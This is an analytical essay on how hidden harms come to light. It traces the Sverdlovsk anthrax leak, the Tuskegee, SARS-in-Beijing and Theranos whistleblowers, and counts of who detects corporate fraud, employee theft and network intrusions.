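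In April 1988, three Soviet physicians presented their account of the outbreak to more than 200 specialists in Washington, Baltimore and Cambridge, Massachusetts. They described 96 cases (79 intestinal and 17 affecting the skin) and 64 deaths. They blamed a 29-ton batch of bone meal that a local plant had not sterilised properly and that farmers had fed to their animals. They also showed photographs of victims' damaged intestines. Almost a third of the intestinal cases were workers at one ceramics factory, which the physicians attributed to a delivery of infected carcasses on 8 April.

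Meselson (1988), in *The Biological Weapons Convention and the Sverdlovsk Anthrax Outbreak of 1979*, called this account plausible and wrote that the American version needed an objective review. He told a Senate hearing in 1989 that the evidence supported the Soviet explanation. Much later he told Statecraft that he had only been reporting what the physicians said and should have made that clear. In the 1988 article he did more than report their views, but he also called for more data, and he had been asking to visit Sverdlovsk for years. He had another reason to distrust the intelligence agencies, which had accused Soviet allies of using toxins known as "yellow rain" in South-East Asia. Investigations he took part in helped discredit that accusation.

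The CIA was not persuaded by the physicians' account. In May 1988 its analysts criticised, among other things, the claim that most victims were men because the head of a household got the largest portion of meat. The analysts were right to be suspicious, but the account seemed convincing because much of it was accurate, including the cluster at the ceramics factory and a nearly correct death toll.

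### Yeltsin's admission and the invitation to Sverdlovsk

Russian journalists began to question the meat story in 1990, when local doctors told them they doubted it. Officials at the laboratory said they had been developing a vaccine in 1979 and knew of no leak. Yeltsin, by then Russia's president, ordered an inquiry in late 1991. In February 1992 he told President George Bush privately that an accident at a biological warfare installation had caused the outbreak. On 27 May a newspaper quoted him as saying that "the KGB admitted that our military developments were the cause".

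Yeltsin gave no further details, which left room for later denials. In September the head of his own committee on biological and chemical disarmament said he doubted the laboratory was the source. But the change of government made an independent investigation possible. Meselson's team spent ten days in the city in June 1992 and returned in August 1993.

### How the field study found the source

Because the KGB had taken the hospital records, the team needed another list of the victims. A member of the Russian parliament supplied one that officials had compiled from KGB files to compensate families. It gave the names, birth years and addresses of 68 people who had died. The researchers compared it with gravestones, hospital lists and notes on 42 autopsies. They removed three people whose tissue did not support a diagnosis of anthrax and added an unidentified man, which left 66 deaths. They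 also identified 11 survivors.

Two Sverdlovsk pathologists, Faina Abramova and Lev Grinberg, had performed autopsies during the outbreak and kept notes and tissue samples that the KGB did not find. Their slides showed damage between the lungs that is characteristic of inhalation anthrax. They had concluded that the victims inhaled the spores before the Americans arrived, and they published this finding in 1993. Their evidence did not show where the spores had come from.

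To find the source, the team had to work out where each victim had been when the spores escaped. The sociologist Jeanne Guillemin directed interviews with the relatives and friends of 43 of the dead and with nine survivors or their relatives.

Most of the victims lived or worked in the south of the city. Of nine who did neither, five had attended military reserve classes at Compound 32, an army base next to Compound 19. Relatives said that the classes began at 8.30 a.m. on Monday 2 April and that the men went home every evening, and in one case they showed diary notes to prove it. If these men inhaled the spores at the base, they did so during the day, on or after that Monday. The first patients fell ill on 4 April, so the release probably happened in the two days or so before then.

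The team knew both the home and the workplace of 66 patients, some of them survivors, and mapped where each had probably been during the day that week. Sixty were in a narrow strip about 4 kilometres long that ran from Compound 19 to the southern edge of the city. Three of the other six, including a truck driver and a telephone worker, had jobs that could have taken them there.

Livestock had died of anthrax in six villages farther south, all along the same line. In Abramovo, 50 kilometres from the laboratory, the first two sheep died on 5 April.

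The researchers then looked for a time when the wind had blown along this line. Koltsovo airport, just east of the city, had reported wind speed and direction every three hours. Between the start of the reserve classes and the first illness, the wind blew from the right direction only on 2 April, from 4 a.m. to 7 p.m. During the rest of the month, fewer than 2 per cent of the airport's reports recorded such a wind. Infected meat could have reached both the factory and the villages, but there was no reason for its distribution to match the wind direction.

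A release on 2 April meant that some victims had carried the spores for up to 43 days before falling ill, though nine or ten days was most common. Meselson and colleagues cited experiments from the 1950s and 1960s in which spores survived in monkeys' lungs for many weeks and some of the animals fell ill only after about 90 days. The best argument for the meat story had therefore rested on a mistaken idea of the incubation period, which could have been corrected from published research in 1980.

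The field study's findings agreed with the American agencies about the source but contradicted many of their details. The Soviet physicians had given more accurate figures than the agencies, but they were wrong about the cause.

| | US agencies, 1979–1986 | Soviet physicians, 1988 | Field study, 1994 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source | Military laboratory | Contaminated bone meal and meat | Military laboratory |
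| Main route of infection | Inhalation, then infected meat | Infected meat | Inhalation |
| Deaths | 40 to 60 at first; later estimates up to 2,000 | 64 | 66 |
| Who managed the response | Almost entirely the military | Civilian doctors | Civilians, with little or no military help |

The number of deaths is fairly certain, but the number of people who fell ill is not. The Soviet figures imply 32 survivors, almost three times as many as the team could identify. The team did not interview anyone inside Compound 19, so it could have missed deaths there. It also could not explain why none of the victims it identified was under 24. Some documents mention a sheep slaughtered in one of the villages on 28 March, before the release, but the team found no record of anthrax being diagnosed in livestock before 5 April.

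### How much anthrax escaped, and why

To estimate the size of the release, the team started with the ceramics factory's pipe shop, 2.8 kilometres downwind, where about 2 per cent of the workers died. It assumed that 8,000 spores would kill half the people who inhaled them, and that people varied in susceptibility as much as the monkeys in a large experiment. The dose d that kills a fraction P of people is then given by

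Φ⁻¹(P) = 0.7 × log₁₀(d/8,000),

where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the cumulative normal distribution. For P = 0.02 the left side is −2.05, so d is about nine spores. According to the team's model of how the cloud spread, a worker in the pipe shop would have inhaled roughly one in every 440 million spores released. That implies a release of about 4 billion spores, weighing a few milligrams.

This result depends heavily on the assumptions. If a dose of 45,000 spores kills half the people who inhale it, and everyone is equally susceptible, the dose at the pipe shop must have been about 1,300 spores and the release 150 times as large, though still less than a gram.

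The Defense Intelligence Agency had estimated in 1986 that as much as 10 kilograms escaped. William Patrick, a veteran of the former American biological weapons programme, said that he and other experts "hooted" at Meselson's figures. Both sides cared about the quantity because less than a gram could have come from permitted research, whereas kilograms would suggest a weapons factory. But a small leak does not prove that the laboratory held little anthrax, because a factory with tonnes of it can also leak a gram.

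Evidence about the laboratory's purpose came from insiders. Ken Alibek had been first deputy chief of Biopreparat, the civilian part of the Soviet biological weapons programme, before he defected to the United States. He testified to Congress in 1998 and published a memoir in 1999. According to Alibek, Compound 19 produced anthrax on an industrial scale. He told the American television programme *Frontline* that workers had forgotten to replace a filter in an exhaust system, but he may have known this only at second hand because Compound 19 belonged to the military. In November 1991 the newspaper *Izvestiya* had printed a slightly different account from a retired general, who had heard from the KGB that someone started work without turning on the safety filters. No outsider has been able to check either account against the laboratory's records.

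### The return to denial

Russian officials were soon denying the leak again. In a 1998 interview Valentin Yevstigneyev, a general in charge of biological defence, said that the laboratory had held only a few ampoules of anthrax in 1979, for testing vaccines. He added that his own computer analysis had favoured sabotage. *Biological Subversive Activity in the Urals* (Petrov and colleagues, 2001), a Russian article, alleged that saboteurs had carried aerosol generators through the streets at night. This new denial abandoned the meat story and accepted that an aerosol had infected the victims.

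Petrov and colleagues objected that a cloud should have harmed the most people near the laboratory, but more fell ill farther away. Meselson's team had already explained that a cloud widens as it travels, so it reaches more people even as it thins. Between 300 metres and 3 kilometres from the laboratory, the dose along the centre line would have fallen by a factor of 40, but the total dose across the cloud's width would have fallen by a factor of only four.

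The Russian writers also noted that American scientists had found several strains of anthrax in the victims' tissue, some of which they traced to North America and South Africa. This is hard to explain if all the spores came from a single culture. But a laboratory can keep strains from many countries, and a local outbreak among sheep would explain the mixture no better. Russia could help settle the question by opening the laboratory, but Western inspectors had not visited it when Frontline reported on the case. Some Russian officials have continued to blame the meat, according to The National Interest's *The Story of the Deadly Anthrax Outbreak*.

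### Who discovered the leak

US intelligence analysts identified the source 14 years before Meselson's team published its proof, but the first signal came from émigrés. Whether these émigrés count as insiders or outsiders depends on how each learned what had happened. None of the sources that Wampler and Blanton describe appears to have worked at the laboratory, although censors have removed many details from the documents. Most seem to have passed on what doctors and residents had seen outside the laboratory, so their reports count as secondhand outside detection. The analysts then found supporting evidence in images and intercepts that their agencies already had.

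The leak took about nine months to discover if the *Possev* report of January 1980 counts as discovery. That report named the right city and source but offered no proof. Yeltsin's public admission came after 13 years, and the field study after more than 15. Outsiders carried out the study, but they needed permission to enter the city and relied on the pathologists' samples, a list from KGB files and the memories of the victims' families.

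Outsiders could have made more progress in 1980. *Possev* had reported a north wind over Kashino, a Soviet journal had named other villages with sick animals, and Koltsovo airport had recorded the wind. Together, these sources could have shown that the villages were downwind of Compound 19 on 2 April. The wind would have explained the line Meselson saw on the map better than a road did, though it would not have proved how people in the city became infected.

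## Harms that insiders exposed: Tuskegee, SARS in Beijing and Theranos

In Sverdlovsk, sheep died along a line of villages that led back to the laboratory, but other harms leave no such pattern. In the Tuskegee study in Alabama, doctors chose not to treat men who had syphilis. In Beijing, military hospitals filled with SARS patients whom the official count left out. In California, Theranos sold blood tests that kept failing its own quality checks. Outsiders could see at most part of each harm, and people who worked for the organisations responsible helped reveal the rest.

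### Tuskegee: a disease that looked like any other

In 1932 the US Public Health Service began recording what untreated syphilis did to Black men in Macon County, Alabama. It enrolled 399 men with the disease and 201 without it, according to *The Untreated Syphilis Study at Tuskegee Timeline* by the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), the federal agency that later ran the study. Researchers told the men they were being treated for "bad blood". By 1943 penicillin was the standard cure for syphilis, but the researchers did not offer it. The men received vitamins, iron tonics and aspirin, according to the Milbank Memorial Fund (2022), a foundation that paid for burials so that families would agree to autopsies.

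Late syphilis can damage the heart and nervous system, but so can many other diseases. In 1969 the CDC reviewed the records of 276 men in the study who had syphilis. Seven had died directly of the disease and another 154 of heart failure, according to the original July 1972 news story (republished by the Associated Press, 2017). Officials could not say how many of the 154 deaths syphilis had caused. A widow or local doctor, who saw one death at a time and had no records to compare, would have had little chance of identifying syphilis as the cause.

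The American Scholar's *Tuskegee Truth Teller* describes a family who took a severely disturbed man to an outside doctor some distance from home. The doctor diagnosed advanced syphilis and gave the man penicillin, which upset health service officials because he was one of their research subjects. The doctor had never heard of the study and had no reason to suspect it existed from one untreated patient.

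### Buxtun's complaints

Peter Buxtun heard that story in a coffee room in San Francisco, where he worked for the health service, finding people who might have syphilis and persuading them to get tested. He called the CDC, asked for everything it had on the study, and received an envelope with about ten reports. At the city library he read about the trial of German doctors at Nuremberg, then wrote a report comparing the study to Nazi experiments. According to The American Scholar, his boss asked not to be named when officials came to fire Buxtun.

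In November 1966 Buxtun wrote to William Brown, who headed the service's venereal disease section, and asked whether anyone had told the men what the study was for. Brown drafted a reply calling them volunteers but apparently never sent it. He summoned Buxtun to Atlanta in March 1967. There John Cutler, a senior official who had worked on the study, berated Buxtun and said the men were volunteers. Buxtun answered by reading from one of Cutler's reports, which acknowledged that the men would not have taken part without the "suasion" of burial expenses.

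Buxtun wrote again in November 1968, warning Brown that an all-Black study was "political dynamite". A five-member panel reviewed the study the next year and recommended continuing it, although one member argued repeatedly that the service had a moral obligation to treat the men. The panel seems to have worried about criticism, but to have been reassured that good relations with the local medical society would make a response unnecessary.

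Buxtun had left for law school by then. When he told journalists he knew about the study, one asked him to let them eat in peace. In 1972 Edith Lederer, an Associated Press reporter, asked whether he had documents. He showed them to her that evening, and she passed copies to Jean Heller, a more experienced colleague.

### Why published papers did not count as discovery

The health service had never hidden the study from doctors. Its researchers had published results since 1936, and the title of a 1964 article mentioned untreated syphilis and 30 years of observation. Anyone who read the article knew what was happening to the men and who was responsible.

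Irwin Schatz, a cardiologist in Detroit, read a paper on the Tuskegee study and sent its senior author a three-sentence letter of protest in 1965. A co-author, Anne Yobs, told her superiors that it was the first letter of its kind and that she did not plan to answer it, according to Portside's *Irwin Schatz, 83, Rare Critic of Tuskegee Study, Is Dead*. Schatz said in Civil Beat's *Hawaii Dr. Irwin Schatz Stand Against Racism Resonates Decades Later* (2013) that he wrote to the author because he did not know what else to do. The Wall Street Journal obtained the letter through a records request in 1972, after the study had become a scandal. At least one other outside physician, Count Gibson, objected.

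Most readers apparently saw nothing wrong with the study. A CDC speaker said at a 2022 event that American medicine had "completely accepted" it, according to The Standard's *Syphilis study whistleblower Peter Buxtun dies at 86*. According to a journal article quoted in UAMS's *Tuskegee study revelations now 50 years old*, senior scientists knew all about the study and did nothing, while the general public saw the problem as soon as newspapers reported it. In Felstiner, Abel and Sarat's terms, doctors had the facts but did not name them as an injury. The men in the study might have done so, but researchers had lied to them about their illness, and as sharecroppers they did not read medical journals such as the *Archives of Internal Medicine*.

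The study was therefore a secret from its victims and, in practice, from the public, but not from the medical profession. Buxtun's contribution was unusual because a determined outsider could have found most of what he revealed in a library. He did learn from a colleague that officials objected when a doctor cured one of the men, which a reader of the journals might not have guessed. But his advantage over outsiders was mainly his persistence. Schatz knew enough in 1965 to go to a newspaper, and doing so might have ended the study seven years earlier.

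The published papers did help once Heller had the leaked documents. In *Tuskegee syphilis exposé at 50* (Breed, 2022), she recalls that the health service refused to discuss the study and that her mother's gynaecologist did not believe it was happening. Then a source remembered seeing something in a small medical publication. Librarians in Washington found a journal that had reported on the study every couple of years, and when Heller confronted the service with it, officials gave in. Her story appeared on 25 July 1972, weeks after Lederer gave her the envelope. The government announced the end of the study that November.

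### SARS: counting patients in closed hospitals

Outsiders played a much larger part in exposing SARS, a severe viral pneumonia that emerged in the southern Chinese province of Guangdong in late 2002. On 10 February 2003, reports of deaths there reached the World Health Organization (WHO) by email and appeared on ProMED, an online service that tracks outbreaks. The WHO asked the Chinese government about the reports, and the next day the government acknowledged 305 cases and five deaths. This confirmed the outbreak in Guangdong but did not show whether the disease had reached Beijing.

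In March, officials briefed the staff of a Beijing military hospital about the virus but told them to keep quiet so that the news would not distract from an annual political meeting, according to Feng (2023), in *Doctor who exposed the size of the 2003 SARS outbreak dies*. Hospital staff told the American journalist John Pomfret that colleagues had moved SARS patients out while WHO officials were visiting, so the officials could not rely on what they saw, according to The New York Review of Books.

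On 3 April the health minister, Zhang Wenkang, announced that Beijing had had 12 SARS cases, three of them fatal. Jiang Yanyong, a semi-retired surgeon at the military's Hospital 301, saw the announcement on television, according to The Japan Times' *The man who tore down the cloak of silence* (2003). Colleagues had told him that a single military hospital had admitted 60 SARS patients, seven of whom had died. He wrote to China Central Television and to Phoenix Television, a Hong Kong broadcaster. Neither replied, but within days somebody leaked the letter to *Time* magazine, according to China Digital Times.

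Time published Jiang's figures on 8 April in *Beijing's SARS Attack* (2003). The same day, an official newspaper reported a total of 19 cases and four deaths in all of Beijing. The next day, PBS NewsHour's *China Accused of Concealing Extent of SARS Spread* (2003) reported that Jiang estimated 106 cases in the city.

Reporters had little means of checking these numbers. When the Associated Press telephoned the hospitals Jiang had named, staff refused to comment. Much of his evidence was second-hand, since he had not treated the 60 patients. But he had signed his statement, which exposed him to punishment if it was false, and he confirmed it to *Time* in person. He had also given specific figures for specific hospitals, which the government could have refuted by letting independent doctors count the patients.

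Outside experts from the WHO visited military hospitals in mid-April and estimated that Beijing had between 100 and 200 cases. On 20 April the government raised its count from 37 to 339 and dismissed Zhang and the mayor of Beijing. Jiang's estimate of 106 had been far closer to the true number than the official figure of 19, though it was probably still too low. He could report only what colleagues at a few hospitals had told him, and the epidemic had also grown in the meantime.

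Jiang's effect is hard to isolate because Pomfret had filed his own report, based on other hospital staff, just before Jiang wrote, and the WHO was pressing for information throughout. The anonymous staff had already shown that hospitals were hiding patients. Jiang said how many and gave his name, so after 8 April the government had to answer a senior military surgeon and party member.

### Theranos: what missing data could not show

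Theranos, a California company founded by Elizabeth Holmes, claimed it could run a wide range of medical tests on a few drops of blood from a fingertip. It began selling tests to the public in September 2013. In February 2015 John Ioannidis, a Stanford professor who studies the reliability of medical research, pointed out that the company had published nothing about its technology in peer-reviewed journals.

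Theranos's secrecy was a good reason for doubt, but a company with a working invention may also keep it secret from competitors. Anyone could have obtained better evidence by sending blood from the same person to Theranos and to an ordinary laboratory and comparing the results. Patients seldom had a reason to do this, because they couldn't tell from a printed report that a potassium level, for example, was wrong.

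Two young employees, Tyler Shultz and Erika Cheung, saw how Theranos produced its test results. Laboratories check their machines with control samples of known content, and do not report patients' results if a machine gets the controls wrong. Shultz and Cheung said that Theranos's own device often failed these checks, and that staff discarded inconvenient readings until it passed. Shultz also objected to how the company handled proficiency tests, in which a laboratory shows its accuracy by analysing samples from an outside body. Theranos ran these samples on other manufacturers' conventional machines, although it was testing some patients' blood on its own device. Volkswagen's cars had similarly passed emissions tests in a mode that they did not use on the road.

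Shultz complained under an alias to New York State's health department, and in April 2014 he wrote to Holmes. Her deputy, Ramesh Balwani, sent a scornful reply, and Shultz resigned. Cheung left at about the same time. Shultz had also tried to convince his grandfather George Shultz, a former US secretary of state who sat on the Theranos board, but his grandfather sided with Holmes.

The Wall Street Journal's investigation began in early 2015, when a sceptical pathologist from outside the company, who wrote a blog about his field, alerted the reporter John Carreyrou. Carreyrou then found former employees, including Shultz and Cheung. He could check their accounts against one another, against internal emails and against the experience of doctors in Arizona whose patients had received doubtful results. His first article, in October 2015, reported that Theranos had been using its own device for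 only about 15 of the more than 200 tests it offered.

In September Cheung had written to the Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), the federal agency that regulates clinical laboratories. Its inspectors carried out a "recertification and complaint survey" of the company's laboratory in Newark, California, finishing on 20 November. They concluded that the laboratory's practices posed "immediate jeopardy to patient safety", according to Fortune (2016). The most serious problems were in haematology, the study of blood. Groden (2016) reported in *Theranos May Have Run Blood Tests Despite Problems With Quality* that 81 patients had received haematology results without adequate quality control in six months.

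These findings confirmed an important part of the complaints, but not all of them. Theranos replied that the CMS had made no findings on the allegations that it cheated in proficiency tests, deleted quality data, and had managers tell staff to keep testing patients despite problems. The company also argued that the inspection did not reflect the current state of the laboratory, and said the laboratory handled fewer than a tenth of its tests, according to Business Insider's *Theranos is putting people's health at risk, US government says*. Evidence about what Holmes knew came out mainly in criminal proceedings. Cheung testified at Holmes's trial, and in January 2022 a jury convicted Holmes of defrauding investors but acquitted her on the charges concerning patients.

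### How long the secrets lasted and how many people knew

| | Tuskegee | SARS in Beijing | Theranos |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harm or concealment began | 1932 | March 2003 | September 2013 |
| Insider's first known complaint | November 1966 | 3 or 4 April 2003 | Early 2014 |
| Public report | July 1972 | 8 April 2003 | October 2015 |
| Discovery lag | 40 years (29 from the adoption of penicillin) | About 5 weeks | 25 months |
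| People who knew (rough estimate) | Hundreds, plus readers of the journals | Probably hundreds | Probably dozens |

Buxtun took his complaint to the people running the study, and more than five years passed between his first letter and Heller's story. Shultz emailed his chief executive, Holmes, about 18 months before Carreyrou's story. Jiang skipped his superiors and wrote to broadcasters at once, and his figures reached the public within five days. Internal complaints can work, but a harm stopped that way may never become public.

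The numbers of people who knew are guesses. For Tuskegee, Grimes used 6,700, the number of officers in the entire modern Public Health Service, which he acknowledged was probably far too high. A firmer minimum is 127, the number of Black medical students who rotated through the unit doing the study between 1947 and 1962. Counting everyone who knew also makes potential whistleblowers look more discreet than they are, because people who see nothing wrong with a secret are unlikely to expose it on purpose. If a thousand people know a secret and 990 of them see nothing wrong, only ten are likely to disclose it deliberately.

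### Do insiders need suspicious outsiders?

An insider's story may be believed only when outsiders already suspect something. If so, insider disclosure is the last stage of outside detection. Two of the three cases support this view. Foreign reporters and the WHO already distrusted Beijing's figures when Jiang wrote his letter, and the two broadcasters that showed no such distrust ignored it. At Theranos, employees' complaints in 2014 had no visible effect until a skeptical pathologist got a reporter interested.

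In the Tuskegee case, neither the journalists in the pizza restaurant nor a family doctor Heller knew suspected the health service of anything. Heller herself at first thought the story could not be true. She still proved it within weeks because she had documents and could find independent confirmation in a library.

Bill Jenkins, a Black statistician at the health service, had less success with the same story. His supervisor, who turned out to be one of the people monitoring the study, told him not to worry. Jenkins and some colleagues then wrote an article and sent it to Black doctors and a few reporters. Seelye's *Bill Jenkins, Who Tried to Halt Tuskegee Syphilis Study, Dies at 73* quotes his wife, who said that he included no background information and that the press did not pick up the story. Buxtun also had a friend at a news agency, so documents may not fully explain the difference.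 But the press did not yet suspect the study when either man described it, which suggests that usable evidence can make up for a lack of suspicion.

If Buxtun had given up as well, Jenkins's article would probably be forgotten. Other insiders may have approached unsuspecting reporters and got nowhere, so three successes cannot show how often insider disclosure depends on outside suspicion. In Beijing and at Theranos, suspicion alone was not enough. Outsiders had general doubts for weeks or months, but they needed insiders to tell them how many patients were in Beijing's wards and what happened when a Theranos machine failed its checks.

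### What disclosure cost the insiders

Buxtun suffered little for his disclosure. He told The American Scholar that he had expected to need a new job, probably outside government, but he left by choice and went on to a career in investments. Heller's story did not name him, and many later accounts of the scandal left him out.

Jiang was briefly a hero, and *Time* made him its Asian newsmaker of the year, according to Michigan Public (2023). But the state kept him under surveillance until he died in 2023, Feng reports, and censors then suppressed even his name, according to LAist's *Jiang Yanyong, the doctor who exposed the size of the 2003 SARS*. The SARS letter was probably not the only reason for this treatment, because in 2004 Jiang also criticised the Communist Party over the killing of protesters in Beijing in 1989, and he later said he had spent months under house arrest and could not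 travel abroad, according to Chen.

Theranos's lawyers accused Shultz of revealing trade secrets and pressed him to sign statements. His parents spent more than $400,000 on his defence, and he became estranged from his grandfather. The lawyers also sent Cheung a threatening letter at an address she had given to almost nobody, and she concluded that someone had been following her.

Punishment is common in larger samples too. The American Scholar cites a study of 216 corporate frauds by researchers in Chicago and Toronto. In more than 82 per cent of the cases where the employee who reported the fraud was named, that employee lost their job, left under pressure or suffered in some other way. Rewards may not make up for this. Another study looked at 26 people who exposed drug companies through lawsuits that entitled them to a share of any settlement. Many collected millions of dollars, but few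 thought it had been worth it. Nearly half had developed stress-related illnesses, and more than 30 per cent were financially ruined.

However, fear of punishment cannot explain all silence. In one experiment, an actor posing as a scientist asked Dutch students to recruit friends for a study that had traumatised earlier volunteers. The students could object anonymously to an ethics committee and risked nothing by doing so. When the researchers described the situation to a similar group, more than 96 per cent predicted that they would refuse or report it. In the experiment itself, over three-quarters wrote the recruiting message and only one in ten reported the scientist.

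People find it easier to dissent when someone else does too. In Stanley Milgram's experiments of the 1960s, volunteers obeyed orders to give another person what they believed were dangerous electric shocks, but none would continue if a second "scientist" objected. Some successful medical whistleblowers have also acted in groups. At a women's hospital in Auckland, a doctor had left early cervical cancers untreated for research, and three colleagues first reported this in a medical journal. As at Tuskegee, the scandal broke only later, after one of them had talked to magazine reporters.

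## What counts of many cases show about who finds wrongdoing

A few famous cases, such as Chernobyl, Volkswagen and Tuskegee, cannot show how often outsiders or insiders expose wrongdoing. Larger counts exist for corporate fraud, theft from employers and computer intrusions, but their results differ widely, mainly because they count different things.

### Who exposed 216 corporate frauds

*Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?* (Dyck, Morse and Zingales, 2009) covers alleged frauds between 1996 and 2004 at US companies with more than $750 million in assets. The *Journal of Finance* published the study in 2010. The American Scholar's figure for how many named whistleblowers lost their jobs or suffered in other ways comes from this study.

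The economists began with 2,171 lawsuits in which shareholders accused companies of misleading them. Law firms file such suits almost automatically when bad news lowers a company's share price, so the list probably includes nearly every serious fraud that became public. The economists kept the 501 suits that concerned large American companies, then removed those that courts had dismissed, those that settled for less than $3 million, and some that did not concern misconduct by management, which left 216. Companies almost never admitted wrongdoing when they settled, so some of these cases may have involved negligence or honest mistakes rather than fraud.

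For each case, the economists read about 800 news articles to work out who had set off the events that exposed the fraud. A research assistant and at least one of the economists classified every case independently, and a year later the economists classified them all again. They credited journalists only if the article gave no source for its information, not even an anonymous employee. For Enron, they credited the Texas edition of the *Wall Street Journal* because it raised the alarm before Sherron Watkins, who is often called the whistleblower. The same reasoning would credit the West Virginia researchers with exposing Volkswagen, rather than the engineer who told regulators about the software.

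The economists used a special rule for short sellers, who sell borrowed shares in the hope of buying them back more cheaply. Short sellers profit from bad news but have reasons to hide their part in spreading it, so the economists credited them with an exposure if bets against the company had risen far above their usual level in the three months before it. This reassigned 17 cases to short sellers, including ten that the companies had seemed to reveal themselves. The rule is generous to short sellers, because a trader can bet against a company without telling anyone what is wrong with it.

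By this adjusted count, the companies' own managers or directors revealed 64 of the 216 frauds, mostly after a change of management or a financial crisis. Other people revealed the remaining 152.

| Who exposed the fraud | Cases | Share of the 152 | Share weighted by settlements and fines |
|---|---|---|---|
| Employees | 26 | 17.1% | 16.8% |
| Short sellers | 22 | 14.5% | 13.9% |
| Financial analysts | 21 | 13.8% | 15.9% |
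| Industry regulators and other agencies | 20 | 13.2% | 9.3% |
| Media | 20 | 13.2% | 23.5% |
| Auditors | 16 | 10.5% | 7.4% |
| Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) | 10 | 6.6% | 5.7% |
| Clients and competitors | 7 | 4.6% | 1.8% |
| Shareholders | 5 | 3.3% | 3.5% |
| Law firms | 5 | 3.3% | 2.3% |

The companies themselves disclosed 30 per cent of the 216 frauds. Employees exposed 12 per cent, more than any other single group apart from the companies. Regulators, including the SEC, can demand records, and together they exposed 14 per cent. Auditors, who see the books, exposed 7 per cent. The other groups in the table, from short sellers to law firms, have no special access, but between them they exposed 80 frauds, or 37 per cent, about three times as many as employees did.

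The true difference between outsiders and employees may be smaller. Dyck and colleagues acknowledge that employees may have secretly tipped off some of the people they credited. If employees had tipped off the media in all 20 cases credited to it, employees would have exposed 46 frauds and outsiders 60. Some analysts were also not complete outsiders, because executives could brief them privately until a new rule in 2000.

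The figures also differ in an earlier draft of *Who Blows The Whistle on Corporate Fraud?* (Dyck, Morse and Zingales, 2007), which covered 230 cases. In that draft, employees accounted for 19 per cent of the frauds exposed by people outside management, industry regulators for 16, the media and auditors for 14 each, and the SEC for 6. The later version has lower figures for all of these except the SEC, and a much higher one for short sellers. In both versions, each group exposed less than a fifth of the frauds.

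Employees were also slower than some outsiders. The median fraud they exposed had lasted about 17 months, compared with nine for analysts. But analysts study published accounts, so they may catch the frauds that show up there early and miss the rest. They would not necessarily have caught the employees' cases sooner.

### Access to information and rewards for speaking

The economists tested what made some groups more likely than others to expose a fraud. Lacking inside information reduced a group's chance of exposing one by 15 percentage points. But when the economists gave more weight to frauds with larger settlements and fines, this effect was no longer statistically clear. They suggest that the cost of gathering information matters less when the stakes are high. The media's share of the frauds exposed rises from 13 to almost 24 per cent when large frauds count for more. This fits the explanation,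 because a reporter can justify months of work on Enron more easily than on a little-known company.

Money had a larger effect, of 23 percentage points. Under the US False Claims Act, a person who reveals a fraud against the government can receive 15 to 30 per cent of the money it recovers. Such rewards are most likely in healthcare, where the government pays many of the bills. Employees exposed 41 per cent of the frauds in healthcare and 14 per cent of those in other industries. In three cases that had settled, the employees received $35 million, $35 million and $70 million.

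The percentages imply that the sample contained only about 17 healthcare frauds, and that employees exposed seven of them. The difference is still unlikely to be due to chance, and the economists tested other explanations for it. Employees were not more likely to speak up in regulated industries generally. Companies with fewer layers of management had more employee whistleblowers, perhaps because staff could see more of what executives did, but this did not explain the healthcare result. The rewards also did not seem to encourage baseless accusations, because weak lawsuits were less common in healthcare than elsewhere.

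Legal protection had no such visible effect. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 strengthened employees' protection against dismissal and required companies to let them report accounting concerns anonymously. The share of frauds that employees exposed then fell from 18 to 13 per cent. The fall could be chance in a sample of this size, but there is no sign that the law persuaded more employees to speak. Protecting employees' current jobs does little to help them if they expect the company to go bankrupt or the rest of the industry to refuse to hire them.

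The share of frauds exposed by auditors rose from 6 to 24 per cent after 2002. The act had banned auditors from selling consulting work to the companies they audited and had taken away management's power to hire and fire them. Auditors had needed some such change, because half of those who exposed a fraud lost the client, compared with about 15 per cent of those whose clients' frauds came out in another way.

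### Employees who report theft to their employer

Employees play a much larger role in *Occupational Fraud 2026* (2026), a report by the Association of Certified Fraud Examiners (ACFE), a professional body for fraud investigators. It covers 2,402 cases from 143 countries and territories, which ACFE members investigated between January 2024 and September 2025. Tips led to the discovery of 43 per cent of the frauds, internal audits 15 per cent and management reviews 13 per cent. Employees supplied 55 per cent of the tips, while customers, suppliers and other people outside the organisation supplied 34 per cent. Tips from employees therefore led to the discovery of about 24 per cent of all the frauds, and tips from outside about 15 per cent.

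These figures are often more relevant to an employer than to the public. Occupational fraud means using one's job for personal gain at the employer's expense, and 90 per cent of the cases involved stealing or misusing the employer's assets. Because the employer is the victim, it usually wants to know. A warehouse worker who tells the manager that a colleague is stealing stock has reported the theft only internally. Of the whistleblowers who did not use a formal channel, 32 per cent went first to their direct supervisor. Someone alerted the media in only 1 per cent of cases.

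In the corporate fraud study, by contrast, the company's management was usually the suspected wrongdoer and investors were the victims. Only 6 per cent of the ACFE's cases involved false financial statements, the type most similar to those frauds. Employees may account for a larger share of discoveries in the ACFE's figures because it is much easier to tell an employer about a thief than to expose the employer publicly. Peter Buxtun and Tyler Shultz also complained internally, but to the people responsible for the harm.

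The ACFE acknowledges that its cases, which come from examiners who chose to answer its survey, do not represent all occupational fraud. A fraud examiner normally becomes involved only after an organisation suspects something, so if the owners are stealing and nobody challenges them, there may never be an investigation to report. Victims often prefer secrecy too. Among organisations that did not refer a case to the police, 35 per cent gave fear of bad publicity as a reason.

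The typical fraud lasted 12 months before anyone detected it, whether through a tip or another common method. Frauds caught by surveillance or monitoring had lasted only six months, while those the organisation learned about from the police had lasted 24 months. An organisation that does not look for fraud may depend on someone else to notice it, which can take much longer.

### Intrusions that victims notice, and those they do not

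Investigations of computer intrusions show more directly how often victims notice harm themselves. The *M-Trends 2026 Report* (2026) summarises the 2025 casework of Mandiant, a Google-owned security company that investigates break-ins for clients. The victim found the first evidence itself in 52 per cent of investigations, someone else warned it in 34 per cent, and the attackers announced themselves in the other 14 per cent.

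When attackers tell a victim about an intrusion, they usually do so because they want money. In ransomware cases, where attackers typically lock an organisation's data and demand payment, they informed 44 per cent of the victims. Another 41 per cent found the intrusion themselves, and 15 per cent heard about it from another party. The attackers' announcements resemble self-disclosure, but the attackers had no interest in keeping the harm secret once they were ready to demand payment.

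The median intruder was inside the network for 14 days before the victim knew. Spies stayed much longer, with a median of 122 days, and so did North Koreans who had obtained remote IT jobs under false pretences. *M-Trends 2026* (Kutscher, 2026) warns that many organisations keep their logs for only 90 days, while intruders using one hidden program remained for nearly 400 days. An organisation that discovers such an intruder after the early logs are gone may never learn how the break-in began or what it lost.

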